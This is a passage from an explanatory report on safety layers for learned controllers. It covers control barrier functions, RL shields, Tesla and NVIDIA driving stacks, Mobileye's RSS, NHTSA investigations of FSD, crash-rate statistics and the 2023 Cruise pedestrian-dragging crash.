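### Control barrier functions

A table of actions suits a valve with two positions, but not a steering angle or motor speed, which can take any value in a range. For continuous actions like these, the counterpart of a shield is a filter based on a *control barrier function*. The standard reference is Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*.

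An engineer writes a function *h* of the machine's state *x* that is positive when the machine is safe, zero at the edge of the safe set and negative outside it. The filter takes the learner's proposed action *u*<sub>prop</sub> and solves

*u*<sub>safe</sub> = arg min<sub>*u*</sub> ‖*u* − *u*<sub>prop</sub>‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*).

The filter picks the action closest to the proposed one that keeps *h* from falling faster than *α* allows. The function *α* is zero when *h* is zero and increases with *h*, so the margin *h* can shrink quickly while it is large but can't shrink at all when it reaches zero.

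Consider a robot that drives towards a wall and can change its speed instantly. Let *h* be its distance from the wall in metres, and let *α*(*h*) = *h* per second. The robot may approach at up to 3 m/s when it is 3 metres from the wall, but only at up to 0.5 m/s when it is half a metre away. At half a metre, the filter reduces a proposed speed of 2 m/s to 0.5 m/s and leaves a proposal of 0.3 m/s unchanged. A real robot needs time to brake, so *h* would also have to account for the braking distance, as the recoverable set does in Simplex.

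Earlier methods didn't allow *h* to decrease at all, which Ames and colleagues considered too restrictive far from the edge. They also give conditions under which their filter's output changes smoothly with the state, which avoids chatter. They demonstrated the approach in simulations of lane keeping and adaptive cruise control. For cruise control, the safe following distance is a hard constraint, and the controller departs from the driver's preferred speed when the two conflict.

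The continuous approach can also enforce temporal logic. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) turns a sequence of timed tasks into barrier functions, finds the most urgent one and adds a small correction to the learner's action to satisfy it.

### Events outside the model

A shield's guarantee covers only what the written model captures. Alshiekh and colleagues name the need for such a model as the main downside of their method. In the game they use to compute the shield's strategy, the agent wins if the environment does something the model rules out. This is reasonable, since no strategy can prepare for everything, but it means the guarantee no longer holds once the real environment departs from the model.

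Suppose a faulty pipe delivers 3 litres per second instead of 2, and nobody draws any water. At 92 litres the shield allows the learner to open the valve. After one second the level has risen further than the model allows, which puts the game in a state that counts as won. The shield then permits every action, even though the tank is close to overflowing. Two seconds later, 9 litres have come in in total and the tank has overflowed.

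The shield also needs the current state as input. In *Seaquest* it read the oxygen level and depth directly from the game's simulator, while the learner received only the screen image. A physical machine has to estimate such quantities from its sensors, and Zheng and colleagues warn that sensor noise and partial views carry over into the symbolic model.

One remedy is to repair the specification while the system runs. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that detects when the environment breaks an assumption in the specification. A program that learns logical rules then rewrites the specification, weakening the goals only when necessary. In *Seaquest* and a mine-pump problem, learners with this shield earned near-optimal rewards and complied fully with the specification.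 A rule that the software can rewrite is no longer strictly a boundary, but a person could review the repairs because they are written in readable logic.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives strict safety guarantees during and after training, but only when the safety-relevant behaviour of the environment is known in advance. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement by using samples from the environment to estimate a range for each transition probability. The shield allows exactly those policies that are safe for every value in the ranges. Because the samples could be misleading, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

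*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) updates its shield more cautiously. Someone must first supply an acceptable shield. The method then uses new data to propose a larger safe set, and adopts that set only if it passes a test on separate data.

A third group of methods replaces the written model with a learned one. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) used a learned world model to predict where each action would lead, but gave up the formal guarantee. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to estimate the probability that a whole option will finish safely. This restores some of the planning ahead that shields usually lose without a full model. In navigation tasks, training was considerably safer than with a shield that checks one step at a time,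 and task performance was about the same. *ProSh* (2025) offers a formal guarantee, but it depends on the accuracy of a learned risk estimate, and the theory covers only environments without randomness.

These methods reduce the work of writing a model but weaken the case for having a shield, because a person cannot check a learned estimate of what is safe by reading it.

### Safe actions that the shield blocks

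Coarse models cause unnecessary interventions. The tank model rounds the water level to whole litres and treats anything below 1 litre as dry. With 3.9 litres in the tank, the shield keeps the valve open only because of this rounding. Closing it would satisfy the written rule, since at least 0.9 litres would remain after three seconds and the inflow would at least match the outflow once the valve reopened. Measuring in tenths of a litre would remove most of the problem, but the game would grow to about 6,000 states. Each additional quantity, such as temperature, would multiply the number of states again.

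Blocking is a bigger problem when outcomes are random, because almost any action may carry some small risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) therefore compares each action with the safest one available and blocks it only if the extra risk is more than the designer has chosen to accept.

The choice of threshold affects results. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes experiments with a two-player version of the game *Snake*, in which each snake tries to eat all the apples of its own colour first. A shield that blocked any move with more than a 1 per cent risk of collision kept the snake away from apples whenever there was slight danger, which gave its opponent time to win. With a 50 per cent threshold, training rewards were slightly better. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), thresholds of 1 per cent and 0.1 per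 cent both worked well in a grid with slippery tiles beside lava. The shielded agents earned high rewards early with few violations, while an unshielded agent reached a reasonable score but fell into the lava throughout training.

Better information can also reduce blocking. In the method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the shield allows every policy that is safe across the estimated ranges, and those ranges should narrow with more samples. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield continually during training. But the learner may have to try a blocked action to find out that it was safe, which the paper treats as a trade-off between safety and exploration.

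A different approach is to train the filter to interfere less. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the filter is itself a learned policy. It receives a fixed penalty for breaking a safety constraint and a second penalty proportional to the squared difference between its output and the proposed action. The designer sets the balance between safety and interference by choosing two numbers.

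A shield that never blocks a safe action can still make a machine perform badly. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that most correcting shields intervene only when the agent is about to do something unsafe, and may then force it into a safe but poor alternative. The paper proposes a predictive shield to improve on this.

### Learners that depend on the filter

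A learner that has never experienced a collision may not learn to avoid one. The *Snake* experiments tested this by training four versions of a snake with a reward that encouraged risky attacks on its opponent. Two versions also received a penalty for every action the shield blocked. Each finished policy then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one that used the 1 per cent threshold.

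| Training | Wins, shield off | Wins, shield on |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, 1% threshold | 698 | 906 |
| Shield and penalties, 1% threshold | 776 | 919 |
| Shield and penalties, 50% threshold | 741 | 925 |

The four policies performed almost equally well with the shield on, but the snake that had trained without a shield was clearly the best when it was off. Penalties helped only partly. The paper suggests that this is because the penalty applies to a move that could lead to a collision several moves later, and this danger is harder to learn from than an actual crash.

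Designers can also remove the shield gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reports experiments in which researchers turned the shield off after 1,000 training episodes, either at once or by applying it with decreasing probability. The learners kept much of their performance advantage because the shield had already helped them find rewards that are hard to reach by chance. Gradual removal led to fewer violations than training without a shield but didn't eliminate them.

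*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues in effect that a policy's dependence on its filter is acceptable if the filter always stays on. It proves that a policy trained with an ideal filter, and then used with the same filter, can perform as well in the long run as the best possible safe policy. An ideal filter changes every unsafe action and no safe one, so the best safe policy remains available to the learner. No filtered policy can do better, because the filter makes every policy safe.

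The researchers tested this with a simulated car in two tasks, reaching a goal among pillars and circling at speed inside a walled square. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by an attempt to stop, and allowed the action only if the car could stop safely. No violations occurred with this filter in five training runs per task. A second filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with either of two unfiltered methods. With either filter, the car's final performance matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods.

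The theorem is strong, but its conditions are hard to meet. A filter built on a coarse model, like the tank's, blocks some safe actions, so it may rule out the best safe policy. The proof also requires a fixed filter, so it doesn't cover shields that adapt as they run. The filter that recorded no violations needed a simulator to try out each action first.

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and trains a policy to work without its filter. A humanoid robot has limited computing power and noisy estimates of its own position, which makes it hard to run a filter on board. During training in simulation, a barrier function corrects the robot's actions, and an added reward encourages it to propose actions that need no correction. The researchers then removed the filter and ran the policy on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs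 under commands that would have made a normally trained policy fail. Without the filter, nothing enforces the written rule on the physical robot, so the evidence for its safety is its performance in tests.

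## Learned driving with and without a written safety layer

A city street has too many possible situations to list in a table of safe actions like the water tank's. For many years, engineers used separate programs to detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path, and they wrote and tuned much of this by hand. In *end-to-end driving*, one trained network handles most of these tasks, taking in camera images and producing a path for the car.

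Carmakers that switch to a learned driving policy have to decide what should check it. Tesla relies on the human driver in its customers' cars. Mercedes-Benz and its supplier NVIDIA also run a conventional rule-based program alongside the learned policy, and another component chooses between the two.

### One network and a supervising driver

Tesla sells its system as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Version 12, which began reaching ordinary customers in January 2024, moved city driving to a single network trained on millions of video clips. According to 42HOW's *End-to-End*, which cites the release notes, the network replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code.

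Tesla gives a fuller account in *Article 39*, the evidence it published to support its application for approval in the European Union. The network learns to imitate good human driving, and Tesla describes keeping a safe distance and obeying traffic signals as "natural emergent properties" of that learning. On this account, the car's following distance comes from training rather than from a value set by an engineer.

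Some components around the network appear to be hand-written. A driver-monitoring system uses a cabin camera and the force on the steering wheel to check whether the driver is paying attention. If not, it issues escalating warnings, then an instruction to take over immediately, and finally slows the car to a stop. This sequence is a transition rule followed by a fallback. A separate runtime monitor is supposed to detect when the cameras' view has become poor and alert the driver.

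Tesla also names "context-aware system limits" as a safety layer, but its overview doesn't include an explanation of what these limits are or whether any hand-written check can block a path the network chose.

FSD is a "Level 2" system, meaning it steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road at all times and remains responsible. In Simplex terms, the driver is both the runtime monitor and the backup controller, and nobody has verified the driver in either role.

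### Two stacks and an arbiter

NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software, which debuted in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, contains two complete driving programs, or "stacks". One is a classical perception and planning stack that NVIDIA describes as safety-certified. The other is a learned, end-to-end stack that runs Alpamayo, a model that combines vision and language and outputs driving actions. According to NVIDIA's announcement of the CLA, the learned stack handles the core driving, while the classical stack adds redundancy and "safety guardrails". The driver still has to supervise the car.

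Public information about the arbiter, the component that chooses between the learned and rule-based stacks, is mostly second-hand. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports a demonstration by Sarah Tariq, an NVIDIA vice-president. The car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which Tariq said is usually the learned stack's. Spyrosoft's *NVIDIA's L2++ to L4 strategy*, a software vendor's account, adds that both stacks propose paths at the same time, and that a mathematically defined limit called the Safety Force Field then restricts whichever path the arbiter picks.

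An arbiter of this kind compares two proposals, with comfort as one of the criteria, whereas a Simplex monitor tests one proposal against a fixed standard. When the arbiter chooses the learned path, the certification of the classical path offers no protection, so any guarantee has to come from the outer limit.

RoboHorizon also reports that the whole system runs on a single chip. Engineers can isolate two programs on one computer, as Nesti and colleagues did with virtual machines, but they have to show that the separation works. If both stacks depend on the same cameras, sun glare could cause errors in both at once.

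| | Tesla FSD in customers' cars | NVIDIA software in the Mercedes CLA |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | The network that chooses the path | The end-to-end stack, which does most of the driving |
| Apparently written | The sequence of driver warnings and the final stop | The classical stack and the outer safety limit |
| Check on the learned path | The driver | The arbiter, the outer limit and the driver |
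| Left unexplained in these accounts | Whether written checks can veto the network | How the arbiter scores safety and comfort, and how often it rejects the learned path |

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the Israeli driver-assistance company Mobileye, is the fullest public attempt to write down a boundary for driving. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes it.

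They begin by giving up on preventing every accident. A car with traffic on all sides can't stop its neighbours from hitting it, and the only way to avoid such situations is to stay in the car park. RSS aims instead for a car that never causes an accident and that allows for reasonable mistakes by others. It turns the legal "duty of care" into mathematics, starting from five rules:

1. Never run into the back of the vehicle ahead.
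2. Leave enough room when moving into someone else's path.
3. Don't insist on right of way when another driver fails to yield it.
4. Take extra care where something may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any accident you can, provided that doing so doesn't lead to a different one.

The first rule becomes a minimum following distance. In the worst case, the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows, at *b<sub>f</sub>*. The rear car takes a time *ρ* to respond, and may be accelerating at up to *a* during that time. It then brakes at no less than *b<sub>r</sub>*. If the cars' speeds are *v<sub>r</sub>* (rear) and *v<sub>f</sub>* (front), the safe distance is

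*d*<sub>min</sub> = *v<sub>r</sub>ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v<sub>r</sub>* + *aρ*)²/2*b<sub>r</sub>* − *v<sub>f</sub>*²/2*b<sub>f</sub>*,

or zero if the result is negative.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The response time is 1 second, the acceleration 2 m/s², the rear car's braking 4 m/s² and the front car's 8 m/s².

- During the response time, the rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 m and reaches 22 m/s.
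- It then needs 22²/(2 × 4) = 60.5 m to stop.
- The front car stops in 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m.

The safe distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m. The formula is simple, but the answer depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 36.3 m |
| Response takes 0.5 s instead of 1 s | 40.4 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 81.5 m |

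Most of the judgement therefore lies in choosing the parameters. A company that sets the rear car's braking to 6 m/s² is asserting that its car can always brake that hard. If worn tyres limit the car to 4 m/s², a car following at 36.3 m would, in the worst case, hit the stopped vehicle in front at about 12.7 m/s (46 km/h), even though its software had obeyed the formula.

A safety rule can also be too cautious. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic could not flow normally if drivers assumed that the car in front could stop instantly, because they would have to treat every moving car as a stationary obstacle. They want regulation to set the rule's values, because these determine what a driver may assume about other people. The values could differ for robots and humans, or for dry roads and ice.

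When the gap falls below the safe distance, RSS requires a "proper response". The rear car may accelerate at up to *a* during the response time, and must then brake with a deceleration of at least *b<sub>r</sub>* until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Like the proof for Simplex, the proof that this prevents rear-end collisions shows that each safe moment leads to another. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a proof of the rule for driving along a lane, checked by a theorem prover for hybrid systems. The proof does not apply if the front car brakes harder than *b<sub>f</sub>*.

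When many cars are nearby, the software calculates a limit for each one separately and obeys the strictest. This works only because the rules were designed so that they cannot contradict each other. Adding even a reasonable-sounding rule could change that. For example, if a car also had to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, it could be required to accelerate and brake at the same time.

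RSS restricts which actions a car may take, and a learned policy can choose among the permitted ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who introduced RSS, propose using reinforcement learning to plan manoeuvres.

### The case for removing written code

Supporters of end-to-end driving think that rules routinely conflict on real roads. When a van has double-parked beside a solid centre line, for example, one rule forbids crossing the line and another forbids blocking traffic. A programmer can rank the two rules, but the right choice also depends on how far ahead the road is clear and whether the van is about to leave, so each exception needs further exceptions.

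In a post reproduced by qwagrox, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, argued that "codifying human values is incredibly difficult" and that it is easier to learn them from data. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports his view that the network can pick up subtle value judgements from real driving.

Elluswamy's second argument concerns the interfaces between modules. Perception software might send a planner a pedestrian's position and speed. If the message has no field for "looking at a phone", the planner does not receive that information. When a single network is trained to drive from images, a mistake in the final path leads to corrections throughout the network, including the parts that interpret the images.

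Alex Kendall, who runs the British company Wayve, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that building a separate network for each application would overload the company. Wayve sells to many carmakers, so it wants one large model that adapts quickly to each of them.

The last argument is that people can't write rules for scenes they haven't imagined, whereas a network trained on a huge fleet's driving may respond sensibly to something new. But rare scenes are also rare in training data. Although a large fleet will record more of them, those recordings don't show how the network will handle the next one.

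Tesla has asked European regulators to let FSD exceed the detected speed limit when surrounding traffic does. Among 708 randomly selected European samples in which the car was over the detected limit, Tesla found that in 98 per cent of high-speed cases it drove no faster than the median of nearby traffic. Tesla considers this appropriate driving that a strict rule would prevent, but it also means that a legal limit, one of the easiest boundaries to write, no longer binds the car. In the United States, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), from the federal road-safety regulator NHTSA, records a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed past schools. NHTSA opened its review in October 2026, and the file contains four incidents and no crashes.

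### The case for keeping it

People who want a written safety layer value being able to inspect it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that if an autonomous vehicle kills someone, we need to know why. An investigator can compare a logged following distance with the RSS formula to see whether the car broke the rule, but a network's weights contain no comparable written rule to check.

Their main argument is about guaranteeing safety. They estimate the chance of a fatal accident in human driving at about one in a million per hour, and think society will demand a rate a thousand times lower from machines. Demonstrating that rate by driving would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles. They argue that the count would have to restart after any change to the planning software.

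Fleet growth has weakened this argument since 2017. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives a total of more than 8.2 billion miles, which would have seemed unattainable then. But those miles aren't a test of the network, because they cover many software versions and human drivers were there to correct its mistakes.

Written code is also easier to repair one fault at a time. An engineer can change a faulty rule and repeat the proof. Engineers can add training examples to correct a network, but retraining may change its behaviour elsewhere, so they have to test everything again. Elluswamy concedes that modular systems may be easier to develop and debug "in the beginning".

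Neither side's case rules out combining written rules with a learned policy. Engineers can write a limit on following distance without also writing rules for passing a double-parked van. The harder problem is that a written layer depends on perception. RSS can calculate the right gap to the car ahead only if the software has detected that car.

### Federal investigations of Tesla's system

That problem is central to one of NHTSA's investigations, which began in October 2024 with four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026, when NHTSA moved the case to a more detailed engineering analysis, it had identified nine crashes, including a fatal one in November 2023 (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA listed six more incidents to examine.

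In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's monitor for degraded cameras failed to detect common conditions such as glare, or alerted the driver only just before impact. NHTSA found more crashes in similar conditions in Tesla's responses, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began developing an improved monitor the day after it reported the fatal crash, and estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents.

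A written following-distance rule would not have helped a car that had not detected the vehicle in front. These crashes are better evidence for independent sensing than for written rules. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and now relies on cameras alone to see the road. A monitor that checks the cameras using only their own images may fail in the same conditions as the driving network.

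A second investigation, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), counts 58 incidents, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries, among about 2.9 million vehicles. Most involved running red lights or entering lanes meant for oncoming traffic. In six reported crashes, a Tesla drove into a junction against a red light, in at least some cases after coming to a complete stop.

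A rule against entering on red would prevent some of these violations, but only where the software had read the light correctly. Some complaints alleged that the car displayed the wrong signal. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to address the issue there. A fix at one junction is weak evidence that the network now handles similar junctions elsewhere.

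In December 2025 NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). Asianet Newsable reports that by then the agency knew of 62 complaints, 14 reports from Tesla and 4 media reports. Two extensions moved Tesla's deadline for supplying crash data from 19 January 2026 to 9 March, according to Electrek's *Tesla is having a hard time turning over its FSD traffic violation* (2026).

A driver-assistance system can be engaged during a crash without causing it. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reported that the car was using driver assistance, and that NHTSA had opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes since 2016. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency, later found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the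 accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

Outsiders often lack the details to make such distinctions. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes federal filings with redactions that leave the public able to learn little from them.

### Crash rates and their limits

Tesla reports 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions with FSD, depending on the type of road, than in Teslas driven manually with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Drive Tesla Canada gives the overall North American count for FSD as 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, or one per 5.3 million miles.

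Tesla acknowledges that its comparison doesn't account for weather, time of day, traffic density or the difficulty of the scene. Drivers choose when to switch FSD on, and may prefer to use it on easier stretches of road. Tesla calls the results observational associations, not causal estimates.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in autonomous-vehicle safety, raised further objections to an earlier set of Tesla's figures. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, notes that the average American car in Tesla's headline comparison is more than 12 years old. Comparing FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features cuts its claimed advantage from 5.9 times to about 1.8 times. Other problems remain:

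- Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was active within five seconds of impact. Federal reporting uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over from a failing system eight seconds before a crash, that crash drops out of Tesla's FSD count.
- A severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it.
- Tesla counts its own crashes mainly by airbag deployments, while the national baseline includes cars towed away without one.

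Koopman concludes that a fair comparison might or might not show that FSD is more dangerous than manual driving. The newer dashboard addresses the objection about old cars but not the one about the selection of easier miles. In June 2026 two senators raised similar concerns in a letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They also pointed out that federal rules don't require companies to report the mileage needed to turn crash counts into crash rates.

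Evidence is also accumulating in Europe. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports Tesla's claim of 4.1 times fewer crashes over 102 million kilometres of customer driving. Tesla's engineers also drove 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision that Tesla attributes to FSD. A system that averaged one such collision every 264,000 miles would still have a 5 per cent chance of having none over that distance.

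All of these figures measure a network together with a supervising driver. Tesla makes the same point, calling it a "fundamental mischaracterization" to judge FSD's safety by its manoeuvres alone. Robotaxi figures come closer to measuring the network by itself, because no customer is at the wheel. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes by Tesla's robotaxis in Austin over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one per 57,000 miles. Tesla's figure for an average driver is one minor collision per 229,000 miles. With only 14 crashes, the robotaxis' true rate could be anywhere from about one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000. The larger uncertainty is whether the two figures count the same kinds of crash, since a company may have to report a scrape that a private driver would not.

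In a Reuters investigation carried by Carrier Management (2026), seven former Tesla data labellers said they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them. Their views deserve some weight, although their job was to review failures, so they saw an unusually bad sample of the driving.

There is much less evidence about the Mercedes. The CLA has a five-star rating from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, and NVIDIA says the car's active safety features contributed to it. Those tests don't measure how well the arbiter chooses between paths. Neither company appears to have published crash rates for the same learned stack with and without the classical one, which would be the most useful evidence.

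### Drivers as supervisors

A supervising driver has to notice a mistake, decide to intervene and do so in time. This gets harder as mistakes become rarer, because each uneventful hour gives the driver more reason to trust the car.

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), drivers on a test track supervised a highly reliable automated car for about 30 minutes. A vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers still crashed while looking at the obstacle. They had seen it and apparently expected the car to deal with it.

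This result limits what driver monitoring can show. Tesla reports that only 2.5 per cent of 513 million lane changes under FSD in North America came within seven seconds of a driver-monitoring warning, which is good evidence that drivers usually satisfy the monitor. But the drivers who crashed on the test track also had their eyes on the road, so a camera that checks where people look might have rated them attentive. Tesla also found that over 90 per cent of drivers in a European study checked a mirror, window or screen before the car crossed a lane line, but the study used engineering vehicles, and test drivers may behave differently from customers.

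NHTSA, the US auto safety regulator, investigated how the design of Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, might undermine the driver's supervision. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks that drivers are paying attention.

An attentive driver also needs time to act. In the traffic-violation case, NHTSA is examining whether FSD makes some moves so unexpectedly that they "forestall the driver's supervision". Some reports describe the car changing into an oncoming lane with little notice. The fixed sequence of warnings cannot help here because it responds to driver inattention rather than bad manoeuvres.

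A better network can make drivers more trusting and so less likely to catch its errors, which offsets some of the safety gain. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a car makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its driver misses 5 per cent of them. It will crash about once every 20,000 miles. Now suppose an improved network makes such an error only once every 10,000 miles, but its more trusting driver misses 28 per cent of them, about the proportion of drivers who crashed on the test track. The car will crash about once every 36,000 miles, so it is less than twice as safe even though the network makes a tenth as many errors. Greater trust in the network would not weaken a written check, although the check would still miss whatever its sensors missed.

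## The Cruise crash of October 2023 and a written stopping rule

Faulty perception can trigger the wrong written rule, as well as leave a rule inactive. On 2 October 2023, a Cruise driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, but a written rule then made it pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

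The taxi belonged to Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors (GM). Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) published both reports together, with much of the technical detail redacted. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and GM. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light. That caution applies less to the timings, which come largely from the car's recordings, and to findings that count against Cruise.

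### From the first impact to the final stop

The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove across the intersection. A woman was crossing the road on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. Times in the table are in seconds from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Time (s) | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
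| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, facing oncoming traffic | 15.0 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software orders braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
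| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | Wheel measurements trigger a second stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest | 0 |

The first two speeds are Koopman's readings from a graph, and the rest are Exponent's figures.

The robotaxi's software had been correctly tracking the woman for more than 30 seconds. A learned model predicted that she would be out of the lane before the car arrived, so the car accelerated while she was still in front of it. She did leave the lane in time, but Koopman considers the acceleration inconsistent with California law on approaching people in crosswalks.

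Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the software checked only whether either would get in the robotaxi's way, and did not account for what would happen if they hit each other.

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the woman by starting to brake 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane. That would have given it about 2.1 seconds to respond to the Nissan's collision. Exponent still concludes in its summary that the robotaxi might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to that collision, which is hard to reconcile with the calculation. A human driver would probably have hit her too, since Exponent estimates that drivers typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

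### Two wrong inputs to a written rule

After a collision, Cruise's software followed a written protocol. Its choice of response depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact had occurred and how severe it seemed. Cruise redacted the full protocol, but Exponent's findings imply roughly these rules for a collision like this one:

- After a frontal impact with a possible pedestrian, make an emergency stop and stay there.
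- After a side impact, make an "outermost lane stop", which means pulling over unless the car is already in an acceptable place at the edge of the road.

The software applied the second rule when it should have applied the first. To locate the impact, it looked up where its tracking system had placed nearby objects just beforehand. The woman was lying so close that the car's body blocked much of the lidar sensors' view of her. They detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

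Even then, the robotaxi should have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its stored map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position and the car moved off after being stationary for about a twentieth of a second.

| Question | What supplied the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Could the object be a person? | Object classification with a cautious default | Correct |
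| Where was the impact? | Object tracking | Wrong |
| What should follow a side impact? | Written transition rule | Pull over, as designed |
| Is the car already at the edge of the road? | Stored map | Wrong |
| Are the wheels moving normally? | Wheel-speed sensors | Correct |

Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. Koopman calls the problem functional insufficiency, meaning that a system can work as its engineers specified and still be inadequate for the situation. Cruise redacted most of the description of its perception software, so outsiders can't tell how much of the tracking was learned. But a written rule has the same weakness whether its inputs come from a neural network, hand-written code or a map.

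Designers can reduce that weakness with cautious defaults, as the protocol did for object type. The software last identified the woman as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact, but losing that label did not affect its response, because the protocol treated any small or unidentified object as a possible person. The protocol appears to have had no similar default for location. If the software had assumed a frontal impact when the location was uncertain, the robotaxi would probably have stayed still.

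Another written rule limited the harm. The woman's body resisted the car's movement, which made one wheel turn out of step with the others. The software treated this as a malfunction and stopped the car. Without that rule, the robotaxi might have kept moving for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to pull over. The software still had not recognised that someone was under the car, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

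### A rule suited to minor collisions

After a minor scrape, it makes sense for a car to move out of traffic, where other vehicles might hit it or it might block an ambulance. Smart Cities Dive reports that Cruise had faced complaints about stranded cars and interference with emergency vehicles almost since its service began. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have influenced the design. California also required driverless cars to be able to reach a minimal risk condition.

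But a minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state, and the robotaxi had already stopped when its software moved it again to look for a better place to stop. Koopman adds that, despite its name, the industry's definition of the term doesn't require the risk to be the lowest available.

Whether the car should pull over or stop where it is depends on how likely it is that someone is trapped. Suppose dragging a trapped person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute. Pulling over is then the worse choice whenever the chance that someone is trapped is above 1 in 10,000. The chance is probably much lower than this after a scraped wing mirror, but much higher after contact with a pedestrian. Cruise's software used its estimate of where the impact occurred to help distinguish such cases, but that estimate was unreliable for people lying low in front of the car, who were among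 the most likely to be trapped.

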